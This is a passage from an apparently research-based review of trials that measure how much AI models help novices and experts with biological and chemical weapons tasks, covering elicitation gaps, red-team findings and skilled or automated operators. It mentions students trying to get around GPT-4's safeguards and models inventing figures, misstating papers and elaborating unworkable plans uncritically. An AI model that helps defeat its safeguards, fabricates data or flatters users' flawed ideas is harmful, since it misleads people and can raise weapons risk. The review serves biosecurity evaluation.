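A bad plan counts as poor use, and so as part of the elicitation gap, if a better prompt would have produced the right plan. If the model would have been wrong however it was prompted, even a skilled user would have had to find the answer elsewhere. Rodriguez and colleagues found signs of both problems, so the count of 31 bad plans includes both kinds of failure. Mid-2025 models handled poor prompts less well than 2026 models do, and they also made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

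### Did better users do better?

If poor use held participants back, we might expect those who used the models more, or had more experience with them, to benefit more. Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern and didn't find it.

They could test it only on cell culture because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. Each result below is an odds ratio for a difference of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one who ranks above five sixths of the group. A ratio of 1 means no relationship.

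| Characteristic | What the ratio describes | Estimate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per session | Odds of success within the AI arm | 1.39 (0.71–2.73) |
| Images uploaded | Odds of success within the AI arm | 0.95 (0.59–1.52) |
| Earlier experience with language models | Change in the benefit of having models | 0.57 (0.28–1.16) |

None of these three results differs clearly from 1. The result for earlier experience fits the poor-use explanation least well, since it suggests that experienced users gained less from having the models. The top of its interval is 1.16, so experience is unlikely to have made the models much more helpful in cell culture. But participants rated their own experience, and people who have used chatbots a lot may not be good at getting laboratory advice from them. The four-hour course may also have reduced some of the differences between participants.

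The result for tokens is much less informative. If an average participant in the AI arm had a 69% chance of success, the interval is consistent with a chance anywhere from 61% to 86% for someone whose token use was one standard deviation higher. Heavier use could have slightly reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it.

These tests could have missed an effect of heavy use as large as that of reasoning ability. Across both arms, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had 1.91 times the odds of success in cell culture, and this relationship was clear in the full data. Tokens and images could be tested only in the AI arm. In that arm alone, the estimate for reasoning was almost the same, at 1.84, but its interval ran from 0.94 to 3.62, which did not rule out there being no relationship.

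The researchers randomly assigned access to the models, but participants decided how much to use them, which could bias a comparison of heavy and light users however large the trial. Someone whose cells keep dying has more to ask about, and if people who struggle ask more questions, heavy use will be associated with failure even when each answer helps. The bias can also run the other way, since people who lost interest may have both used the models less and given up on the task. In addition, tokens per session covered work on every task, although the test looked only at success in cell culture.

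Even an unbiased count of tokens would be a poor measure of skill. A participant who got a correct plan from a single message, by including the right sequence and stating the goal precisely, would look like a lighter user than one who spent thousands of tokens on vague questions and repeated requests to try again. Skilled use means giving the model the information it needs, noticing when an answer is wrong and acting on the correct ones. Judging this requires reading the conversations, as Rodriguez and colleagues did.

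Participants who used the models more did not succeed more often, but this is compatible with almost everyone using them poorly. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take more prompting expertise than participants had or acquired during the study. If so, the participants who used the models most would only have done more of what wasn't working. The trial included no expert users, so we can learn little about what an expert would have achieved by comparing beginners with one another.

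Cell culture was also the wrong task for detecting the effect of skilled prompting, because participants could get good instructions for it most easily and more than two thirds of the AI arm succeeded. Prompting skill should have mattered more in cloning, where the models' answers were less reliable, but only 12 people in the AI arm completed that task.

Participants' opinions of the models are just as hard to interpret. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI arm came to think the models were helping them less, while people in the control arm increasingly believed that models would have helped. The AI arm may have reached the models' real limits, or may have been disappointed by answers to poor questions. In both arms, more people named YouTube as helpful than named any single language model. This shows that video was valuable, but not that it was more helpful than AI overall,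 because people in the AI arm who named a language model were divided among several products.

### The limits of advice

YouTube's popularity fits a different explanation for the weak result. Much of laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skills that people usually learn by practice and by watching others, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Even a perfect written answer may be of limited use to someone who can't yet carry it out, and a better prompt won't give a beginner the manual skill.

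The trial's evidence for this explanation is mixed. Of the 29 people with a workable cloning plan, 17 still failed, so choosing the right materials and method was often not enough. But of the core tasks, novices did best at cell culture, which supposedly depends heavily on tacit knowledge. More than half of the control arm succeeded at it without a teacher or a model. The evidence that models helped was also strongest for cell culture, which suggests that written advice can be useful for manual work.

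The cloning figures allow a rough estimate of what better planning could have achieved. If all 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials had used a workable plan, and had succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the AI arm, compared with 18% of the control arm, giving the AI arm a sizable lead on cloning instead of a small deficit.

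This estimate is probably generous, because the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory. But it assumes that skilled use would improve only the plan. A good user might also have got help diagnosing failed experiments, which would raise the 41%. On these assumptions, most people with a correct plan would still fail, and better prompting alone would not make a novice reliable in the laboratory.

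In a smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), it was also hard to separate the effect of advice from the effect of skill. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person without the model and three with it completed the work. After a second attempt, the totals were three without the model and four with it.

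The study was a pilot, and its staff helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by helping them write a prompt. It therefore can't show what novices would have achieved alone, and its observations are more useful than its scores. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, participants found the video and audio distracting and mostly went back to text. That version also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Those problems seemed to go away with o1, but participants then complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down. These observations are another reason not to assume that the people in the larger trial who never uploaded an image lost much by it. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that a lack of skill, more than a lack of knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person.

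Hong and colleagues warn that their result "may not be appropriate" as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models, better software built around them and more experienced users could all increase the benefit. But the trial was also easier than real work in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning, and never asked participants to combine the tasks into a single project.

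They also point out that the competing explanations can all be partly right. Benchmarks may exaggerate how much models help untrained people, and the trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could do. Of the three core tasks, cloning offers the most direct evidence that participants did worse because they used the models badly, since so many of them failed at a step that needed no laboratory skill. Measuring how much worse they did would require giving the same planning problem and the same mid-2025 models to people skilled at using them.

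## Do experts in the field gain more from the same model than novices do?

A trained biologist would probably have caught many of the bad cloning plans that the Cambridge novices followed, so experts might gain more from a model than novices do. But a trained biologist might also have drawn up a workable plan without a model, in which case the model would have added little. Novices would then gain more, because they have more to learn.

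A simple formula covers both arguments. Let *b* be the share of a task that a person gets right without the model, and *c* the share of the remainder that the person gets right with its help. If the model never turns a right answer into a wrong one, then

uplift = (1 − b) × c

Novices have a low *b*, so they have more left to gain. Experts should have a higher *c*, because they are better at getting useful answers and recognizing them. Suppose a novice gets 10% right alone and an expert gets 60%. The novice has 90 points left to gain and the expert has 40, so the expert gains more only if the expert's *c* is more than 2.25 times the novice's. If the novice closes 20% of the gap and the expert closes 50%, the novice gains 18 points and the expert gains 20. If a better model lets the novice close 30% while the expert still closes 50%, the novice gains 27 points and the expert still gains 20.

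Someone whose skill is between a novice's and an expert's can gain more than either. With the first model, a person with some training who scores 35% alone and closes 40% of the gap to a perfect score gains 26 points.

### Two early studies

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and the graders did not know who had used the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the model raised the experts' mean score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. For completeness, the gains were 0.82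 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons.

The experts gained more than the students, but they also used a different version of GPT-4, so their larger gain isn't clear evidence that knowledge helps people use a model. The experts had a research version that answered risky questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The research version also tended to give longer lists and more figures. The students, whose median age was 25, were more experienced than OpenAI had intended, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

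Even if the experts and students had used the same model, the study would have been too small to settle whether experts gain more. It had about 25 people in each of four groups, and the experts' accuracy gain exceeded the students' by 0.63 points on a ten-point scale. A difference of that size would be clearly distinguishable from zero only if the standard deviation of individual scores within each group were below about 0.8 points.

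In a small sample of conversations from OpenAI's study, the experts asked more detailed questions than the students did, even though very few of the experts used language models regularly and about half of the students used one every day. Knowledge of biology seems to have shaped the questions more than familiarity with chatbots did. However, on two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it, so even a model from 2023 could make up for some missing knowledge.

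In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three planned fictional attacks, with each member allowed up to 80 hours over seven weeks. The researchers tried to give each of the 12 teams a strategist, a biologist and someone familiar with language models. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a model from the summer of 2023. Specialists in biology and security rated the plans' viability from 1 to 9. Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

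Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios. Two had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. The third was highly experienced with language models but not with biology. The table gives the viability scores for that scenario, with a dash where RAND had no such team.

| Team | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed skills | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
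| Little knowledge of biology or AI | – | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Skilled with AI, no biology experience | – | – | 5.24 |

The two teams with little knowledge of either subject had a model, but wrote the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. The table has no similar team without a model, so we can't tell how much the model helped them.

The AI-skilled team got the highest score in the study, but Mouton and colleagues found from the chat records and from talking to the team that the model contributed little to its success. The team's members had read the academic literature carefully and interpreted it well. Their score is therefore weak evidence that skill with models matters more than knowledge of biology. The team also started late, and only four specialists scored its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half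 a point would put this team behind the best of the original 12, which scored 5.11.

RAND concluded that a team's makeup mattered more than whether it had a model. Refusals may partly explain this, since model A declined to answer many detailed questions and most teams that had it went back to searching the web. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the limitations of the RAND and OpenAI studies made them more useful for shaping later research than as definitive findings. The models in both studies are now so old that the size of either result is weak evidence about current ones.

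### Why a higher ratio need not mean more uplift

Two trials that Anthropic ran on its 2025 models found larger effects. In the Claude Opus 4 trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model scored 2.53 times as high on average as those with only the internet. In the Claude Opus 4.5 trial, biologists with PhDs wrote a detailed protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA, and those with the model scored 1.97 times as high on average as those without it.

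The two ratios can't show that less-trained people gain more from a model. Anthropic ran the Opus 4 trial to judge the danger from people with basic technical backgrounds, but the trials differed in the model, task and scoring as well as in the people, and any of these could explain the difference between the ratios.

A ratio also depends heavily on how well the control group did. On a test with a maximum score of 100, a group can have a ratio of 2.53 only if similar people without the model average less than 40. Experts who average 60 without the model cannot have a ratio above 1.67, even if they all score 100 with it. Experts will therefore tend to have lower ratios than novices, however much the model helps them.

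The following scores are invented, but they produce the two published ratios.

| | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less-trained group | 20 | 50.6 | 2.53 | 30.6 |
| Expert group | 40 | 78.8 | 1.97 | 38.8 |

Here the expert group has the lower ratio and the larger gain. Changing the scoring can reverse the order of the ratios. If easy items added 20 points to everyone's score on the less-trained group's test, that group's scores would become 40 and 70.6. The gain would still be 30.6 points, but the ratio would fall to 1.77, below the expert group's.

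The Opus 4.5 trial was also small. Anthropic reported, when it later compared the results with those for newer models, that 10 people used the model and 11 were in the control group. The company checked protocols for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail, and those written with Opus 4.5 contained 5.6 on average. Measured by the ratio, the PhD biologists gained a good deal from the model, but their protocols would not have worked. Only a trial that gives experts and novices the same model and the same task, with a control group for each, could show which of them gains more.

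### What experts noticed when they probed the models

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model. Anthropic's system cards from 2026 include remarks by red teamers, experts who tried to use the models for dangerous purposes. These remarks help explain why uplift might vary with expertise, though they don't measure uplift.

More than a dozen specialists tested Claude Mythos Preview for biological uses. Several of them independently told Anthropic that the model was most helpful in areas the user knew least about. They valued its ability to compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session. One expert cautioned that the model might seem more helpful outside a user's own field partly because its mistakes are harder to recognize there.

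This observation fits better with large gains for trained people working outside their specialty than with novices gaining most. The people who made it were accomplished scientists comparing their own field with neighboring ones. A virologist who asks about an unfamiliar branch of chemistry lacks particular facts but can read a paper, judge whether an experiment makes sense and ask a follow-up question. In the formula, *b* is low and *c* is still fairly high, which is the combination that produces the largest gain. A beginner also has a low *b* but lacks the high *c*.

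The chemistry tests of Claude Mythos 5 more directly suggest that experts gain more. Anthropic found that the model performed at a level that matched the user's scientific expertise, and that greater expertise and better elicitation both drew out more capability. Specialists in chemical weapons defense rated its help at or near the level of a knowledgeable specialist. In a separate exercise, chemists without that background did similar work, and their ratings clustered at a moderate level.

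The chemists in the second exercise all had PhDs, although Anthropic called them non-experts. Seven had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift over that small control group, so people without specialist knowledge benefited too. However, these chemists would have counted as experts in OpenAI's study if they had been biologists. Neither exercise provides much evidence about novices in the sense used for the Cambridge trial.

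The ratings are also hard to convert into uplift. On Anthropic's scale, a 3 means the model is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Help of that quality might greatly improve the work of someone with no specialist to ask, but it might only save a specialist time. Experts also disagree in their ratings. Anthropic reports that when three chemists rated Claude Mythos 5.1, two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0.

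Reviewers agreed more about how the models' weaknesses affect people who know less. Mythos 5 presented figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up, and the only way to tell was to recalculate them. Its laboratory protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them. When it went beyond the published literature, participants needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. These weaknesses reduce *c* more for novices than for experts.

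The models also tended to develop whatever idea the user supplied. In the Mythos Preview trial with PhD biologists, graders found cases where the model had elaborated an unworkable proposal without challenging its premise. This tendency helps users who start with a sound idea, but those who start with a bad one may get a long, convincing plan that fails. Anthropic observed much the same with Mythos 5.1, where weak questions produced weak answers. This fits the finding that knowledgeable users caught errors that others carried forward.

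Some of the remaining errors have become harder for a novice to detect. Anthropic noted that Mythos 5.1 almost never invented a citation but sometimes misstated what a real paper had found. Anyone can check whether a paper exists, but noticing that a summary of it is wrong takes familiarity with the field. Better models could still narrow the gap between experts and novices, because newer models work better with poor prompts. If a model became so reliable that everyone closed nearly all of their gap (*c* close to 1), novices would gain most because they started lowest.

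There are signs that AI narrows the gap between specialists and generalists who have PhDs. In exercises that gave both groups a partner skilled in AI, generalist biologists came close to specialists or surpassed them. Results from Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, slightly favor specialists. According to passages of its system card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a team of specialists in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, wrote the highest-rated report, though no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

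The red-team evidence gives good reason to think that experts get more out of a given answer than novices do. It doesn't establish that experts gain more overall, because the reviewers did not attempt the same work without the model. Together, the remarks are most consistent with the largest gains going to people who have scientific training but lack a specific piece of knowledge.

### Does expert uplift matter more?

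After the Active Site trial, some people concerned with biosecurity argued that researchers were testing the wrong participants. They said expert uplift matters more for catastrophic risk and appears earlier, because people who know what to ask and can judge the answers will be able to use a model's new abilities well before beginners can. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, experts may have been benefiting for years, so a developer that waited for that result before restricting a model would be acting on a late warning.

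They also pointed out that some of the best-known biological attackers were not novices. People with graduate degrees led the biological program of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and a senior researcher at a US Army biodefense laboratory was probably responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001. Mouton and colleagues attribute Aum Shinrikyo's failed attempt to use botulinum toxin to a poor understanding of the bacterium that produces it. A group that has scientific training but lacks one area of knowledge is in the position where red-teamers found the models most helpful.

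The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill millions of people if given the chance. There would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only about a one in five chance of even one among the 200,000 Americans with biology PhDs.

With these numbers, even small effects on novices matter. If a model raised the success rate of malicious PhDs by 20 percentage points, it would add 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 expected successful attacks. It would add the same number of attacks through novices if it raised their success rate by only 0.013 percentage points, or about one in 7,500. A trial with 77 people in its AI arm could not detect an effect that small.

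But a novice's chance of completing an attack may rise by even less. An attack involves several difficult steps, and failing at any one can stop it. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success at each step from 10% to 20% and an expert's from 60% to 80%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the steps are independent and nobody gets a second try. The table shows how many successful attacks the model would add among the 300 malicious novices and the 0.2 malicious experts.

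| Number of steps | Added through novices | Added through experts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.00003 | 0.020 |

With five steps, the novices add nearly twice as much risk as the experts, and with ten steps they add almost none. The probabilities are made up, but the example shows that the number of people in each group isn't enough to determine which adds more risk. The answer also depends on how many steps would stop a beginner, and that number falls if models get better at guiding people through the hard ones or if outside laboratories do some of the work.

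People who favor studying experts answer the numerical argument in two other ways. First, experts with harmful intent are rare but do exist, as the historical cases show, and each of their attempts is likely to do more damage. Second, expert uplift would be a useful early warning even if novices eventually account for most of the danger. The second answer is stronger because it holds even if experts are not the larger threat, though it assumes that expert uplift arrives first. That is plausible for work where models still make serious errors. It is less clear for well-posed questions like those Zhang and colleagues used, on which novices with 2025 models already made large gains.

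Considering only novices and PhDs also leaves out the many people in between. One response to the argument was that over the next couple of years, the main uplift will go to people with roughly a bachelor's degree in biology or chemistry who are good at using AI. They are much more common than PhDs and should get past more of the steps that stop beginners. Anthropic's lower threshold describes a similar group.

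### No laboratory trial with experts

All of the evidence about experts so far comes from written work. A literature review from mid-2026 covered 11 uplift trials and found none that tested experienced biologists in a laboratory, and no such trial seems to have appeared since. Experts are hard to recruit, and they differ in skill much more than novices do. For example, a postdoctoral researcher with three years of experience and a professor with twenty both count as experts. Anthropic said in the Mythos Preview system card that it was supporting longer studies of how tacit knowledge and laboratory skills affect risk.

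More than half of the Cambridge novices who had a workable cloning plan still failed to carry it out. Trained biologists would fail less often, so laboratory work could increase the experts' advantage. But they would also complete more of the work without a model, which leaves less for it to add. Experts would almost certainly achieve more than novices with the same model, but their uplift could be larger or smaller.

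## What happened when skilled operators used the same model?

The most direct way to find out how much of a model's capability ordinary participants leave unused is to give the same model and task to a more skilled operator. A study can do this with a *maximal-elicitation condition*, in which people skilled at using the model, or an automated setup they built, try to get the most from it. Standalone models have played a similar role on benchmark questions. For more open-ended work in biology, there are three small comparisons.

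### An operator who already knew the answer

In late 2024, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who co-founded SecureBio, had co-written a 299-page technical report, not yet public, on the dangers of mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical organisms made entirely of mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and the report concluded that releasing them could be catastrophic. This was far from obvious, since all 43 people who wrote the report and a companion article had at first doubted that such bacteria could thrive in the wild. The report came out in December 2024, so the models of the time could not have learned its conclusions in training.

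Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, describes an experiment he ran before publication. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the report, had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror version of a common bacterium. Esvelt randomly assigned ten to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two to use web search alone.

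Esvelt then put the same questions to Sonnet and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, himself, trying not to give away anything he knew. As a handicap, he stopped after 15 minutes and submitted each model's own summary of the conversation. Each answer was scored out of 100 using a rubric based on the report, with a few bonus points available. Esvelt also scored a 2010 magazine article, the most relevant result a web search would find.

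| Who answered | Help | Answers | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | Sonnet and web search | 10 | 28.5 |
| Biologists | Web search only | 2 | 43.5 |
| Magazine article from 2010 | – | 1 | 36.0 |
| Esvelt | Sonnet | 1 | 80.2 |
| Esvelt | Haiku | 1 | 5.0 |

The ten biologists with Sonnet scored between 16 and 40, and only two of them beat the magazine article. On average they did worse than the two people without a model, but two people are far too few to show that Sonnet lowered scores. The comparison with Esvelt is much clearer. Using Sonnet, he scored twice as high as the best of the ten biologists, in a quarter of the time.

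Sonnet also did the grading, and a model may score its own writing too highly. But across five separate gradings, Esvelt's summary scored between 71 and 86, while no biologist with Sonnet ever scored above 47. Such bias is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Esvelt proposes that a model's ability to reveal a new threat develops in four stages.

| Stage | Who can get the model to explain the threat |
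|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody, not even an expert who already knows about it |
| 2 | An expert who already knows about it |
| 3 | An expert who doesn't know about it |
| 4 | Someone with no relevant skill |

On mirror bacteria, Haiku was at stage 1 and Sonnet at stage 2. Esvelt hopes developers could use stage 2 as an early warning, giving them time to add safeguards before a later model reaches stage 3. He acknowledges that a new model might skip a stage and that the same model might be at different stages for different threats. In practice the stages overlap, since a model may explain a threat in some conversations and miss it in others.

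#### Did the prompts supply the answer?

Sonnet's high score would mean little if Esvelt had led it to the right conclusions. The paper reproduces the models' summaries but not his conversations with them, so readers can't directly check whether he did.

Haiku's score suggests that Esvelt didn't simply tell the models the answer, since even a weak model can repeat what it has just read. Haiku kept answering that mirror bacteria couldn't survive anywhere, even when Esvelt repeatedly asked it to explain itself and give examples. But a hint too subtle for Haiku could still have helped Sonnet, and Esvelt writes that he can't be confident he gave the two models equal help.

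An operator can also give away the answer by challenging a model only when it is wrong. If a question has two possible answers, a single "are you sure?" points to the other one. Esvelt tried to avoid this by asking Sonnet to give examples and reconsider whether or not it was right. That tactic takes no knowledge of the subject, so any user could copy it.

Esvelt couldn't avoid knowing which topics mattered, and he thinks his score "almost certainly benefited" from being able to steer clear of tangents. In the one full set of grades the paper prints, six of the ten biologists with Sonnet got no points in the largest category, worth 31 points, because their answers didn't discuss it. The ten averaged 3.5 points in that category, against 25 for Esvelt's summary, and this difference accounts for about 40% of the gap between their total scores. Mentioning the topic to the biologists, without telling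 them the right conclusion, might have closed much of the difference.

The 52-point gap therefore reflects both skill at questioning a model and knowledge of what it should answer. An attacker looking for a new threat could have the skill but would lack the knowledge, so we expect their score to fall somewhere between the biologists' and Esvelt's. We can't tell from the study where it would fall, because nobody in it was skilled with models but unfamiliar with the report.

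Esvelt's 80.2 doesn't measure anyone's uplift either, because he could have answered the questions without Sonnet. His score shows that the model could work out far more than the biologists got from it. They were most often misled by Sonnet's answer that the bacteria would be unable to grow, and they largely accepted its first answers, much as novices in the Cambridge trial followed bad cloning plans. They also had only an hour, and Esvelt notes that real attackers may be more persistent.

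The study is a single case, with one operator and one question. Nobody can repeat it fairly with newer models, because the report is now public and may be in their training data. Those models also handle poor prompts better, so we can infer little about the size of today's gap from the 52-point gap.

### Five automated runs and twelve biologists

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a comparison that didn't depend on an operator who knew the answer. The company repeated the virology trial it had run with Claude Opus 4.5. The participants were again biologists with PhDs, who had 16 hours over three days. Twelve used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders scored each protocol against a 96-point rubric and again counted its critical failures, out of a possible 18.

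Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol in five *agentic runs*, in which the model worked through the long task by itself and had access to more tools than the participants did. Anthropic had seen signs in earlier trials that people weren't getting everything they could from the models and their tools, and it wanted to know whether an automated setup would close that gap.

| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Mean critical failures out of 18 |
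|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview in agentic runs | 5 | 4.0 |

The runs averaged 0.3 fewer failures than the biologists with the same model, which is well within the noise. The five runs had between three and five failures each. If the biologists' counts had a standard deviation of about 1.2, which fits the figures that Anthropic published, the 95% confidence interval would extend roughly one failure either side of 0.3. The runs could therefore be better than the biologists by more than a whole failure, or somewhat worse. The table has another sign that these averages are noisy, because biologists with Opus 4.6 averaged one more failure than biologists with its predecessor, although the earlier group had an extra day to spread their hours over.

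The five automated runs ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the twelve participants who used Mythos Preview. The worst run was about level with the middle of the group, and the best beat about ten people. If runs and people were equally good, all five runs would have only about a 7% chance of outscoring the bottom half of the participants. This suggests that the automated setup avoided the worst results, even if it didn't lower the average number of failures much.

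A participant wrote the best protocol, which had two failures, one fewer than the best automated run. But there were 12 participants and only five automated runs, so if all were equally able, a participant would write the best protocol 71% of the time (12 in 17). The result therefore doesn't show that a person can get more out of the model than an automated setup can.

#### A small difference can hide a large gap

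The biologists finished 0.3 critical failures behind the runs on average, but that difference reflects both how well they used the model and what their own knowledge added. The runs had only the model's knowledge. Suppose the biologists' poor use of the model caused two extra failures on average, and their expertise prevented 1.7. They would still finish 0.3 behind, even though the elicitation gap was several times larger. The result is equally consistent with biologists who used the model almost perfectly and added nothing to it, so it can't establish that people skilled enough to get a PhD in biology leave little of a model's ability unused.

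A novice chatting with Mythos Preview wouldn't have that expertise to make up for poor use, so they would probably have written a worse protocol than the biologists did and fallen further behind the agentic runs. But a novice with the automated setup could have handed in its protocol unchanged and matched the average PhD biologist. On this task, then, the runs are better evidence of what untrained people could attain than of what the biologists were missing.

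The runs also fell short of the best possible use of the model, because Anthropic tried only five and no biologist steered them or corrected their output. An expert who started from the best run and spent 16 hours looking for mistakes might have ended up with fewer than two failures. Nobody tested this combination of expert and model, though it is probably closer to how a skilled attacker would work.

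Better elicitation of the kind Anthropic tried would not have changed how it interpreted the trial. The company would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable, but both the biologists and the runs averaged well above that. It also stressed that even a perfect protocol would be hard for experts to carry out.

Running Mythos Preview as an agent didn't solve the more open-ended problem of planning a catastrophic scenario either. Anthropic gave the agent the same planning task it had given ten biologists, and the agent's plans had critical shortcomings like theirs. Specialists had done better with the same model, which suggests that knowledge of the subject helped more than automation. But the comparison favors the specialists, because they rated the feasibility of their own scenarios, while outside experts graded the biologists' plans.

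### Biologists paired with AI experts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, describes an exercise run with Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator. To supply the missing skill with language models, Anthropic paired each of six PhD biologists with an expert in using them. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Because the task was beneficial, Anthropic could test frontier research skills without asking anyone to plan an attack.

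Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and two of them were world-leading experts on the kind of disease in question. The other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the results, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

The graders estimated that producing the same strategies without AI would have taken 40 to 95 working days, and 72.5 on average. By that estimate, the teams worked about 36 times as fast, since their 16 hours is two working days. But each team had two people, so if the graders meant one person's time, the saving in labor was about half as large. The graders were also guessing, because no team attempted the task without AI.

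Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and the same task. This time the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams. Graders couldn't reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan, and the strongest generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' advantage seemed to come from noticing technical details that the model missed, such as a trade-off between two parts of a design. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic gave no new estimate in working days.

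| | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist teams | 3 | 2 |
| Generalist teams | 3 | 3 |
| AI expert on every team | Yes | Yes |
| Who scored higher | Two generalist teams beat every specialist team | Specialist teams, by a small margin |
| Estimated time without AI | 40–95 working days | – |

Neither exercise had enough teams to show whether specialists or generalists do better. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places among six teams by chance one time in five. But a large advantage for specialists would probably have shown up in at least one exercise. The results are reasonable evidence that a microbiologist with a strong model and an expert to operate it can come close to a leading specialist on a planning task like this one.

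#### What did the AI experts add?

Anthropic wrote that the first exercise suggested access to Mythos 5 had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". But every team, including the generalists', also had a partner who was an expert in using the model, so it is impossible to say how much the partner contributed.

Anthropic's exercise could not show how much the AI experts contributed, because every team had one. If an AI expert added 30 points to any team's score, the generalist and specialist teams would all gain 30 points, and the difference between them would stay the same. It would also stay the same if the AI experts added nothing and any biologist could have got the same results from the model alone. A trial with ordinary participants would miss most of what the model can do in the first case, but very little in the second.

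Differences in skill among the AI experts could also have affected the rankings. Each team's score depended on both members, so a generalist team might have won because its AI expert was unusually good. With only five or six teams, chance could easily have given one side the better AI experts.

Anthropic's general experience suggests that the AI experts did matter. It wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that getting the best scientific performance from a model still takes a lot of expertise in both science and language models and, often, repeated attempts. It found that a model's abilities "rapidly diminished" when users steered it poorly. Three months later, the company still considered the process difficult and error-prone, even for expert researchers with plenty of experience using models. This is an informed opinion, but Anthropic published no measurements to support it. If Anthropic is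 right, even the teams with AI experts probably fell short of the best possible use of the model.

A second trial, with Mythos 5, suggests a limit to how much an expert AI user can help. Five teams planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Each had a PhD biologist, someone with operational expertise and a heavy user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task. They also had a better model and more varied skills than the ten biologists who had attempted a similar task with Mythos Preview, but every plan still had critical gaps.

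Skilled operators can fix only some of a model's weaknesses. Anthropic thought that better prompting and software could probably stop Mythos 5 from inventing citations and losing track of a project's constraints over a long session. It found that these measures only partly fixed Mythos 5.1's failures. Gaps in the model's knowledge and its shortage of new ideas remained "even with persistent effort", and it tended to settle on the same design however people prompted it. Skilled attackers would face the same limits, so these limits reduce the available uplift itself and are not part of the elicitation gap.

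Later releases have added little on this point. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested the model before its September release. The executive summary of the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 across the chemical and biological tests. A specialist team again came first in the November results for Mythos 5.2 that Mowshowitz quoted. None of these results shows how the same biologists would have done without an AI expert's help.

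### Does autonomy narrow the gap?

An operator's skill matters most when the model needs a lot of direction. Autonomous models break a task into steps, choose tools, check their work and retry when something fails. If they do this well, a novice who can only state a goal may get much the same result as an expert who would once have guided the model through each step. In the protocol trial, an early example, runs with no biologist involved did about as well as PhD biologists using the same model.

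There are also signs that newer models depend less on an operator's judgment about tools. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, models predicted which altered versions of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. Some attempts included training data that looked relevant but was potentially misleading, because it described a different type of the virus. Several earlier models did worse with this data than without it, and a skilled operator could have helped them by warning them about it. Mythos 5 did about equally well with and without the data, so the warning would have helped it much less.

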